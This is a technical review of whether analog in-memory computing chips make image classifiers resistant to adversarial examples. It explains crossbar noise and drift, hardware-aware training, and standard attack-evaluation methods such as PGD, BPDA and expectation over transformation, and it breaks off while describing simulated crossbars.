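# Adversarial training under analog hardware noise: real defence or obfuscated gradients

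## Analog inference hardware, its errors, and adversarial attacks

Analog in-memory computing runs a neural network on a memory array that both stores the network's weights and carries out the multiplications that use them. The array works with physical quantities, usually conductance, voltage and current, and its results differ slightly from those of a digital processor. Several groups have reported that networks on such hardware, mostly simulated, are harder to fool with adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) added what they describe as the first test on a physical chip. The hardware errors could explain these findings in two ways. They might make the network's decisions more stable, so that fewer harmful alterations exist. Or they might only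 make the measurements an attacker uses to find harmful alterations unreliable, in which case the alterations are all still there and a more careful attacker would find them.

### How a crossbar multiplies

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector of inputs. A conventional processor must first fetch the weights from memory, and Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that at small batch sizes this can take more time and energy than the arithmetic itself. An analog array avoids this transfer by doing the multiplication where the weights are stored.

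The array is a crossbar: a grid of row wires and column wires with a memory device at each crossing. The conductance of a device represents a weight, and the voltage on a row represents an input. By Ohm's law the current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so each device performs one multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law the currents that flow into a shared column wire add up, so the wire performs the sum. For column *j*, with conductances $G_{ij}$ and row voltages $V_i$, the current is

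$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i .$$

All columns deliver their currents at the same time, which makes the whole operation a matrix-vector product.

A column has two devices, of 10 and 20 microsiemens (a siemens is one ampere per volt), with 0.2 volts applied to the first row and 0.1 volts to the second. Each device passes 2 microamperes, so the column carries 4. If the programming was slightly off and the devices really have 10.8 and 19.1 microsiemens, the same voltages give 2.16 + 1.91 = 4.07 microamperes, an error of just under 2%. With the two voltages swapped, the ideal current is 5 microamperes and the real column delivers 4.90. The size and sign of the error depend on the input, but the same input gives the same error on every run.

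Real designs add other components to this core. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage or a pulse, and an analog-to-digital converter reads each column. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers commonly represent a weight with two devices in separate columns and subtract one current from the other. Digital circuits usually compute the functions between the layers.

### Systematic error, fixed noise, fresh noise and drift

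Systematic error is the part of the deviation that the circuit itself causes and that recurs whenever the input is repeated. Wire resistance is the standard example. Voltage drops along each wire, so devices farther along it receive less, and the drop grows with the current. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) simulates an extreme case in which a column's weights run in order from −1 to 1 and the input is constant. The output should be zero but is far from it. The effect is much smaller when the weights are in no particular order, as is usual. The converters also add systematic error because they round every value to a limited number of levels and clip values outside their range.

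Fixed noise arises when the chip is programmed, because it is difficult to set a nanoscale device to an exact conductance and the results scatter around the target. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020) measured this scatter on phase-change memory, a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when glassy. The team programmed 10,000 devices to each of 11 conductance levels, correcting each device over several rounds. The standard deviation was below 1.2 microsiemens at every level, on a range of 0 to 25 microsiemens. The errors of 0.8 and 0.9 in the example above are therefore ordinary.

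Each read adds fresh noise. The main sources in the memory devices are 1/f noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, and random telegraph noise, in which the conductance jumps between distinct levels. Amplifiers at the edge of the array add more. In their simulations, Rasch and colleagues redraw the read noise for every matrix-vector product, while Lammie and colleagues redraw it once per batch of inputs. Both methods are simplifications, because 1/f noise has slow components, so two reads in quick succession will share part of their error.

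Drift is the slow change of the stored conductances after programming. In phase-change memory the usual explanation is structural relaxation: the atoms of the glassy region gradually settle into a more stable arrangement, and the region conducts less. Joshi and colleagues describe it by

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\,(t/t_0)^{-\nu},$$

where $t_0$ is the time of a first measurement and the exponent $\nu$ averaged about 0.06 on their devices. With that exponent a device loses about a fifth of its conductance between 25 seconds and 1,000 seconds after programming. That was enough to ruin an uncorrected image classifier, whose accuracy fell to the 10% of random guessing within about 1,000 seconds. Most of the damage was a common shrinking of all weights, though, and one scaling factor per layer kept accuracy above 92.6% for a day.

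Each type of error poses a different problem for an attacker. Anyone who knows the circuit can simulate systematic error. Fixed noise differs from chip to chip, so an attacker has to measure the particular chip rather than rely on its design, and the measurements are useful only until drift makes them inaccurate. Nobody can predict fresh noise, but an attacker who can run the same input many times can estimate its average. Chip designers can use averaging too. Rasch and colleagues mention averaging several passes through an array, which is significantly slower and uses significantly more energy.

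Researchers differ on which hardware errors they treat as random. Lammie and colleagues include small circuit effects, such as wire resistance, in the random noise at the column outputs of their chip model. This may be a fair approximation for predicting accuracy, but it matters more when judging a defence, because an attacker could calculate effects that the model treats as random.

### Training a network for such hardware

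A network trained in ordinary floating-point arithmetic usually loses accuracy when someone programs it onto an analog array. Hardware-aware training is the common remedy. In the version of Joshi and colleagues, each forward pass during training adds random Gaussian errors to the weights, while the backward pass and the weight updates use the clean ones. The size of the errors comes from the hardware: a typical conductance error of 0.94 microsiemens on a range of 25 gives noise of 3.8% of the largest weight in a layer. Written as an objective, the training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss *L* on average over the data (x, y) and over random weight errors ξ:

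$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, L(\theta+\xi, x, y).$$

Joshi and colleagues programmed all 361,722 weights of a small image classifier onto a phase-change chip, read the conductances back and ran the network in software with those values. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, was 93.75%, compared with 93.87% for the original network.

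Rasch and colleagues extended the method to drift, converter limits and noise at the column outputs, and applied it to 11 networks in simulation. The training does not use the fault map of any particular chip, so the same trained network can be programmed onto many chips. Below are some of their test errors one hour after programming.

| Network and task | Digital | Analog, no retraining | Analog, hardware-aware training |
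|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, small images (CIFAR-10) | 5.8% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Wide ResNet-16, small images (CIFAR-100) | 20.0% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-50, large images (ImageNet) | 23.9% | 32.5% | 24.8% |
| DenseNet-121, large images (ImageNet) | 25.6% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| RNN-T, speech recognition | 11.8% | 28.2% | 12.4% |

Five of the 11 networks performed within 1% of the digital original, where 100% is the gap between the original and random guessing. Noise at an array's inputs and outputs did more harm than errors in the weights, even when Rasch and colleagues scaled both to the same average error in the product. So a single figure for a chip's noise is not much use for predicting how a network will behave on it.

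The drawback of hardware-aware training is that retraining takes data and, for a language model, a great deal of computation. Karfakis and Gupta cite analog language models whose training took billions of tokens. They instead transform the weights and inputs mathematically before programming, so that the ideal result stays the same but large values no longer dominate the array. In their simulation of resistive memory with 6-bit output converters, one day after programming, the untreated language model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on a set of benchmarks, and the transformation brought it back to 72.2% without retraining.

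### How far the chips have come

Physical chips hold far fewer weights than the largest simulated models. Karfakis and Gupta simulated models with up to 14 billion weights, while the largest chip in a comparison by Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) holds 76 million. Their paper, *3D-NAND-CIM*, describes a prototype from IBM and the memory maker Micron that bonds a logic chip onto 3D flash memory of the kind found in solid-state drives. The prototype holds 24 million weights, at more than ten times the density of the best earlier chip in the paper's comparison. It was tested with an image classifier of 11 million weights, with the matrix products run on the chip and everything else in software. The classifier scored 95.96% on CIFAR-10, against 96.39% when run entirely in software. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was wider, at 76.57% against 79.8%.

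Analog hardware still produces errors. Narayanan and colleagues give the spread of the error in a matrix-vector product as 4.1% of the largest output, which corresponds to weights of between 3 and 4 bits. They list 7.4% and 2.7% for two phase-change chips from 2023. Engineers are working to reduce these errors, so the next generation of hardware may well have less of the noise that a defence would rely on.

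Several companies are bringing analog chips to market, though most of the public information about them comes from the companies themselves. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026) reports that TetraMem has manufactured a resistive-memory chip, completed initial checks, and expects to supply evaluation samples in the second half of 2026. In Harold's interview for *Mythic and Videantis* (2026), the head of Mythic, which computes in flash cells, described the analog part as a matrix multiplier that covers 95% of the work and needs digital hardware for the rest. EnCharge sells its chip on plug-in cards for laptops and workstations, according to Flaherty in *PCIe cards tap analog in-memory compute for low power AI inference*. IEEE Spectrum explains that EnCharge's chip multiplies with simple logic and adds up the results as charge on capacitors, with no analog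 conductance to misprogram. Findings about memristor or phase-change noise therefore may not apply to it.

### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that lies close to an ordinary input x and that the network nevertheless classifies wrongly. "Close" needs a definition, and the usual one for images is a limit on the change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon .$$

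The number ε is the attack budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value, from 0 to 255, change by at most 8, which a viewer will hardly notice. The budget must be small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. Lammie and colleagues set the upper limits of their attacks by looking at altered images and finding the point at which the correct label changed.

Such small changes can do damage because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If a sum over all of them has weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and every value moves by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the values move by the same amount in random directions, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. A network can therefore tolerate a good deal of random error, such as hardware noise, and still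 fail against a much smaller error chosen by an attacker.

How well an attacker can choose a perturbation depends on their access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and its weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each input value. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or prepare the attack on a substitute network. Analog hardware blurs this distinction because an attacker may know the trained weights perfectly but not the actual conductances on the chip.

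### Two attacks: PGD and Square

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here *L* is the loss of the network with weights θ on the true label *y*, ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient with respect to the input, α is the step size, and Π clips every value to the permitted range around the original image and to the range of valid pixel values. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. If the gradient becomes negative, the value moves back down.

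The formula uses only the sign of each gradient component. An error in the gradient doesn't affect the attack where the component is large, but it can flip the sign where the component is small and move the pixel in the wrong direction. This is one way hardware could defeat PGD without removing any adversarial examples, a condition known as obfuscated gradients.

The Square attack is a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients. At each step it picks a random square patch of the image, pushes the colour values inside up or down to the limit of the perturbation budget, and queries the network. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class shrinks. The patches start large and get smaller. Lammie and colleagues included Square in their tests because hiding gradients does not stop it. Noise that varies between queries can still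 mislead the attack, because each decision compares two noisy scores and a single error can make it keep a useless patch.

### Adversarial training and how to score a defence

Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences on digital hardware. It trains the network on attacked inputs, with the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

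The inner maximisation searches for the worst permitted change to each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this change has little effect. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice people approximate it with a few steps of PGD against the current weights. With ten steps, each weight update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The result depends on the quality of the inner attack, because there is no reason to expect a network trained only against weak attacks to withstand strong ones.

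Hardware-aware training minimises the average loss over random errors in the weights, whereas adversarial training minimises the maximum loss over deliberate changes to the input. Success at the first does not imply success at the second, because random errors largely cancel in a sum over 3,072 pixels, while an attacker can choose changes that add up.

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Lammie and colleagues instead report the adversarial success rate, which counts only the inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack and gives the share that the attack turns into errors. A system can do better on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose a digital network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack causes errors on 418 of those 950. The attack's success rate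 is 44% and the network's robust accuracy is 53.2%. If an analog version classifies 850 correctly and the attack causes errors on 340 of those, the success rate is lower, at 40%, but so is robust accuracy, at 51%. Analog chips nearly always lose some accuracy even without an attack, so a low success rate alone is weak evidence that the hardware protects the network.

On a chip with fresh noise on each run, the network can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so either score has to be averaged over repeated runs. Both scores also describe the network against one particular attack. A stronger attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

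## How device errors disturb an attacker's gradient

PGD requires the attacker to compute a gradient. On an analog chip that gradient may be wrong, noisy or impossible to obtain, and the attack can then fail on an image even though a harmful alteration of it exists. Researchers testing digital defences met the same problem years earlier, and most methods for dealing with it come from their work.

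### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them appeared strong because PGD could not use their gradients. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits on the attacker set in each defence's original paper.

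The paper sorts obfuscated gradients into three classes by cause. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, typically because the computation contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, which makes the attacker's gradient change from one random draw to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in very long computations, where the product of many derivatives shrinks towards zero or becomes very large. This can happen, for example, when a defence feeds an image through a network many times before classifying it. Running a network on an analog chip does not make the computation longer, so this last class matters least here. The nearest equivalent is a converter that clips large values, because beyond the clipping limit its output no longer changes with the input and the derivative is zero.

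Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence may be obfuscating gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success.

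Each of these should be impossible if the gradient attack works properly. For example, an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole picture. The list may not catch every case, according to the paper.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, showed the second sign. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy in the original white-box test, but adversarial images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, so attackers who knew less did more damage. Athalye and colleagues then built a white-box attack that reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without the encoding.

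Nobody designed analog hardware to hide gradients, but its errors can do so all the same. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, themselves compare crossbar errors to gradient obfuscation. The device errors of the previous section act on the gradient in separate ways, and it helps to write the attacker's estimate as

$$\hat g = g + b + \eta .$$

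The attacker needs *g*, the gradient of the chip's average loss. The bias *b* is an error that stays the same every time the attacker repeats the calculation. The noise η changes each time and averages to zero.

### Gradients of the wrong network

An attacker who has the trained weights but not the chip will probably compute gradients on a digital copy. These gradients are biased estimates of the chip's gradients, because the chip computes with slightly different weights and its wires have resistance. Systematic error and fixed noise both cause this bias.

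The size of a device error is a poor guide to how much it biases the gradient. An error that added the same small current to a column for every input would leave that layer's derivative unchanged, although it would shift the values passed to later layers. An equally small error that changed sharply with the input could make the gradient point in the wrong direction. The error from wire resistance varies smoothly with the voltages, so its effect on the derivative should usually be modest.

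An attacker can get a more accurate gradient by modelling the hardware better. Someone with direct access to an array can measure its fixed noise by applying a voltage to one row at a time. Each column current divided by that voltage is the conductance of one device, so an array with 256 rows needs 256 such reads, repeated a few times to average out the fresh noise. An attacker who can only submit images and observe outputs must instead fit a model to input-output pairs, which is harder. In one comparison by Roy and colleagues, however, an attack built on the wrong crossbar model was weaker than one that ignored the hardware.

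An attacker without access to the target chip can still simulate many chips with different programming errors and average their gradients. This gives the gradient for a typical chip. It is a biased estimate of the target's gradient because the target has its own programming errors, and simulating more chips will not remove that bias.

### A chip with no backward pass

Software computes a gradient by backpropagation, which runs the network forward, then goes through the layers in reverse and multiplies by the derivative of each. A chip built for inference does only the forward run. Its converters also round values, and a rounding function is flat except where it jumps from one step to the next. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so even a perfect simulation of the chip, differentiated exactly, would yield a gradient of zeros.

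The attacker could instead estimate the gradient by nudging each input value up and down and measuring the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, this takes 6,144 queries per gradient. Fresh noise in each reading also makes the estimate less accurate. If the nudge is 1/255 in each direction, the attacker divides the difference between two readings by 2/255, which also amplifies the noise. Noise of 0.01 in each reading becomes noise of about 1.8 in the estimated slope.

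Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this situation. The attacker runs the real computation forward and records the values that enter and leave each layer. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces any step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that resembles it. For a crossbar layer, the natural choice is the ideal matrix product, so the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the trained weight matrix and treats the converter's rounding as the identity function. Roy and colleagues attacked their simulated crossbars this way, running forward passes on the hardware model and computing derivatives with ideal arithmetic.

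The attacker should substitute the smooth function only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed, probably because derivatives depend on the values at which they are computed. A ReLU, the most common function between layers, passes positive values and blocks negative ones, so a small error in its input can switch part of the gradient on or off. Recording the chip's real intermediate values avoids that error, but the attacker then needs access to those values as well as the final output.

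BPDA works well on functions that behave like rounding. Thermometer encoding without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under the attack in its original paper, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with a ramp on the backward pass and cut accuracy to 1% at half that budget.

The approximation also introduces bias, though, and sometimes a lot of it. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner measured this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), using BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations before classification. They chose a version whose transformations all have exact derivatives, so that they could compare exact derivatives with approximations. All the attacks averaged over the randomness in the same way.

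| Gradient through the transformations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Exact | 26.06% |
| Identity (as if the transformations did nothing) | 41.25% |
| BPDA with small trained networks | 65.28% |

BaRT's original evaluation used the trained networks, which made the defence look far stronger than it was. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest, among other causes, that a small convolutional network cannot imitate a crop, which moves pixels a long way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends approximating only the part of a defence that has no derivative and differentiating the rest exactly. On an analog system, an attacker would use exact derivatives for the digital functions between the layers and BPDA for the arrays and converters. The ideal matrix product is probably a much closer stand-in for a crossbar than a small network is for a crop, but that depends on the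 device, and an attacker would have to check it.

### Fresh noise and the average gradient

Fresh noise leaves the attacker with a gradient that is right on average and unreliable on any one read. The remedy is expectation over transformation, or EoT: compute the gradient under many random draws and follow the average. The method first dealt with random changes to the input image. *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) writes it for noise injected inside the network, which is the form closest to device noise. With ξ for the noise and *n* draws,

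$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(x,\xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_x L(x,\xi)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(x,\xi_i).$$

The left side is the gradient of the expected loss, which the attacker wants to increase. This gradient equals an average of ordinary gradients, which the attacker can compute.

The gradient and the expectation can be swapped if, for almost every draw of the noise ξ, the loss is differentiable at *x* and changes near *x* at a rate of at most K(ξ), where the average of K over the noise is finite. The difference quotients that define the gradient are then bounded by K(ξ), so the swap follows from the dominated convergence theorem. An ordinary ReLU network with Gaussian errors in its weights meets this condition at typical inputs, even though ReLUs have kinks.

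EoT alone can fail on a network with converters. For example, a converter might round to whole numbers while the hardware adds noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 to its input. With an input of 2.3, the converter outputs 2 on 70% of reads and 3 on the other 30%, so the average output is 2.3. If the input moves to 2.4, the average output also moves to 2.4. The average therefore has a slope of 1, but the derivative on every single read is zero, so EoT's average of those derivatives is also zero. BPDA with the rounding step replaced by the identity gives a slope of 1, which is correct in this case. Real noise won't match the converter's step size so neatly, but the example shows why an attacker on analog hardware needs both methods.

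Averaging *n* independent reads divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so the useful quantity is the probability of getting that sign right. For Gaussian noise it is

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|g|\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where *g* and σ now stand for the mean and the standard deviation of one component, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the mean is 0.2 of the standard deviation. One read gives the right sign with probability Φ(0.2) = 0.58, little better than a coin toss. With 25 reads the probability is Φ(1) = 0.84, and with 100 reads it is Φ(2) = 0.98. Components with a larger mean need fewer reads, and these are also the ones that contribute most to the attack.

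The attacker also has to choose what to average over the noise draws. Standard EoT averages the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues got less noisy gradients by averaging the network's raw output scores and then maximising the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct class. For a fixed wrong class, that gap is linear in the scores, so averaging a limited number of draws adds no bias. In their measurements, the attacks with the least gradient variance were also the strongest.

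### What happened to earlier randomised defences

Stochastic activation pruning sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random on each run. The original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack, averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and fixed a numerical instability in the gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. At the larger budget, accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attacked image as correct if the network classified it correctly in at least one of ten runs.

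Random resizing and padding resizes an image at random and places it at a random position on a blank background. In the defence's original evaluation, the strongest attack left 32.8% of images correctly classified. That attack optimised against a small fixed set of random patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that it overfitted to them. When they drew new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to 0.0%. The original paper had dismissed an attack over a larger set of patterns as computationally impossible. Of two other defences from the same year, one rebuilds an image after randomly dropping pixels, and the other replaces its patches with clean ones. Both are random and non-differentiable, and EoT with BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% for each.

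BaRT lasted longer. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a differentiable version for maximum robustness and tested it on Imagenette, a set of large photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 89.04% without an attack and 70.79% under standard EoT, which would look like a strong result. Their own attack, which used less noisy gradients and a better optimiser, reduced accuracy to 6.34%. Standard EoT had the right objective, but its gradients were too noisy to achieve it in the steps allowed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 33.83% under standard EoT and 29.91% under their attack. Some robustness therefore remained, but less than the 45% to 47% of adversarially trained networks without randomness.

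*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) describes a more recent defence designed to counter averaging. It passes images through a set of small filters, trained so that the gradients through different filters differ. (The name has nothing to do with conductance drift.) If the gradients differ enough, their average is small compared with their spread, which is the hard case in the sign calculation. In the paper's own tests on ImageNet, with a ResNet and a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 84.66% without an attack and 53.78% under PGD with EoT. Adding BPDA weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 60.19%, as expected, because the filters are differentiable and the approximation only discards information. Given what happened to BaRT, the 53.78% is best read as an upper limit until other groups have attacked the defence.

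### Averaging leaves the bias in place

For an average of *n* independent reads, the expected squared error of the attacker's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_n - g\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where σ² is now the total variance over all components. More reads shrink the second term and do nothing to the first. For single components the consequence can be worse than a lack of progress. Take the component from before, with a true mean of 0.2 noise deviations, and let the attacker's hardware model add a bias of −0.3. The average that the attacker measures is now −0.1, which has the wrong sign, and each extra read makes the attacker more certain of it.

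| Reads averaged | Probability of the right sign, no bias | Probability of the right sign, bias of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) demonstrate this at large scale in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They studied purification defences, which run an image through a long random process meant to remove an attacker's changes before classification. Computing exact gradients through so many steps had needed too much memory, so earlier evaluations used approximations. The defence introduced in *Stochastic Security* (2020) was tested with one such approximation, BPDA with EoT, which that paper called the strongest known attack on preprocessing defences. Du and colleagues saved the intermediate images and random draws, then recomputed each step during the backward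 pass, which roughly doubled the running time but kept memory use constant.

They ran BPDA and exact-gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 20 draws per step. Against purification with a diffusion model, BPDA left 86.08% accuracy and exact gradients left 41.76%. For the defence from *Stochastic Security*, rebuilt with smooth activation functions so that exact gradients behave well, the figures were 49.80% and 6.08%. Both attacks used the same number of draws, so the gap comes from the bias in BPDA's approximation. An evaluation of an analog chip may have the same weakness if it uses many EoT draws but a crude hardware model.

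### PGD also averages across its steps

The noise changes at every step of an iterative attack, so some of it averages out even if the attacker takes only one read per step. If a pixel's gradient has the right sign with probability 0.58 on each read and the budget is 8/255, a single full-size step moves the pixel by 8/255 in the right direction 58% of the time and by the same amount in the wrong direction otherwise. The average shift is 1.3/255 in the right direction, or 16% of the maximum.

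With many steps of 2/255, the pixel's value moves up and down within its budget. Each position is 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4, times as likely as the one a step below it, so the pixel is usually on the correct side of its starting value. Its average shift settles at 3.8/255, or 47% of the maximum. With steps of 0.5/255, the average shift reaches 6.7/255, or 83%, after a few hundred steps, because wrong moves cancel before they shift the pixel far. The calculation assumes a constant gradient and independent noise. In a real network the gradient changes as the image does, so the errors only partly average out across steps.

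The theory that Sitawarin and colleagues cite points the same way. For a smooth convex problem, the error after *T* noisy gradient steps is of the order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

Averaging *n* reads in each step replaces σ with σ/√n, so the second term depends only on the product *nT*, the total number of reads. Neural network losses are not convex, so this is only a guide. Momentum strengthens the effect by carrying a running average of past gradients into each step. In the Imagenette attack, removing momentum but keeping the other improvements left 51% accuracy instead of 6%. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps before its progress levelled off.

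This helps to explain why EoT sometimes adds nothing. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EoT no stronger than ordinary PGD on a randomised network, and takes this as evidence that the ordinary gradients were reliable. Either the noise was small or the PGD steps had already averaged it. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports that most stochastic pre-processing defences have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. Where noise does matter, a few draws per step can bring most of the benefit. In the transfer attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), increasing the draws from one to five helped a great deal, but increasing them to ten added little.

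Restarting the attack from several random points does not correct for the noise, because every restart follows the same kind of noisy gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* criticises one evaluation on these grounds for relying on restarts.

### Slow noise and drift

The √n rule requires independent reads, and reads from a real device are only partly independent. If every pair of reads has a correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

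$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right),$$

which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of just 0.1, the component from the earlier example has the right sign after 100 reads with probability 0.73 instead of 0.98, and unlimited reads would only raise this to 0.74. The correlation in 1/f noise fades as the time between reads grows, so an attacker can reduce the problem by spacing the reads out.

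Spacing the reads out gives the conductances more time to drift. The attacker then averages over a changing network, so the result reflects the chip during the measurements and is biased for a later attack. How much this matters depends mainly on how long ago the chip was programmed, because drift follows a power law and slows down. With the exponent of about 0.06 that Joshi and colleagues measured on phase-change memory, conductance falls 22% during an hour of reads that starts one minute after programming, but only about 0.2% if the hour starts a day after programming.

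A uniform fall in conductance mostly scales the gradient and leaves its signs unchanged. The harm comes from variation between devices, because some drift faster than others, which changes the ratios between weights. An attacker can deal with this by remeasuring the chip periodically or by counting recent reads more heavily.

### Attacks without gradients

The Square attack and other gradient-free methods avoid two of the problems above. They need no backward pass, and an attacker who queries the target chip doesn't rely on a hardware model that could be wrong. This makes them a useful check on PGD. If Square breaks more images than PGD does, the PGD gradients are faulty.

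Fresh noise still affects gradient-free attacks such as Square, because each of Square's decisions compares two noisy scores. When the true improvement is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the noise in one score, the comparison is correct with probability 0.56. Averaging 25 reads of each score raises that to 0.76, but an attack of 1,000 queries then takes 25,000 runs of the chip per image. If an implementation stores the best score so far, one lucky reading can also stall the search, because better patches then fail to beat it.

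The result can be misleading, as the tuned BaRT defence shows. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested it with AutoAttack, a standard package that runs three gradient-based attacks and then Square on the remaining images. They counted an image as broken if the network misclassified it even once at any point in the process. Square lowered the accuracy from 78.03% to 77.34%. The team's own gradient attack lowered it to 6.34% under a stricter rule, so nearly all of the images that Square could not break had adversarial versions within the budget.

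*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites a claim that randomisation is the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. Gao, presenting the work on the limitations of stochastic defences, concluded that such defences are mostly insecure under standard attacks but still make black-box attacks harder. A failed Square attack on a noisy chip is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The paper on feature-level smoothing takes Square's weaker performance relative to PGD as confirmation that the defence's gradients are sound, but noise in a randomised network's scores could produce the same ranking.

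## Protection that depends on the attacker not knowing the hardware

An attacker who computes gradients on a digital copy of an analog network gets a biased gradient, and averaging does not remove the bias. A tester can measure how much of a chip's apparent robustness depends on this bias by attacking the chip twice, first with digital gradients and then with the hardware included in the attack. Roy and colleagues ran both attacks on simulated crossbars, and most of the protection disappeared in the second.

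### Three simulated crossbars

The simulation follows a method introduced in *GENIEx* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2020). It starts from circuit simulations that include the resistance of the wires, the voltage sources and the sensors at the column ends. They also include the non-linear behaviour of the transistor beside each memory device and of the device itself, whose current grows faster than its voltage. The device model makes current proportional to sinh(V/V₀), with V₀ at 0.25 volts. The device therefore passes 18% more current at 0.25 volts, and 81% more at 0.5 volts, than a linear extrapolation from very low voltages would give. Resistance lowers the current and the non-linearity raises it, so the two errors partly cancel. A model with resistance alone overestimated the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 12 percentage points.

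Circuit simulation is too slow for a whole image classifier, so Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small neural network with 500 hidden units to imitate it. For a 64×64 crossbar the emulator takes 64 row voltages and 4,096 conductances. It returns one number per column, the ratio of the ideal current to the real one:

$$f_j(V,G) = \frac{I_j^{\text{ideal}}}{I_j}.$$

Dividing the ideal current by this ratio gives the real current. The ratio is easier to learn than the current because a small network is poor at multiplying its inputs. To run a classifier, the simulator splits each weight matrix into crossbar-sized tiles and each 16-bit number into 4-bit pieces, passes the pieces through the emulator, and adds up the results digitally.

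The non-ideality factor, or NF, summarises a crossbar's error as the average relative shortfall in its output:

$$\text{NF} = \text{avg}\left[\frac{I^{\text{ideal}} - I}{I^{\text{ideal}}}\right].$$

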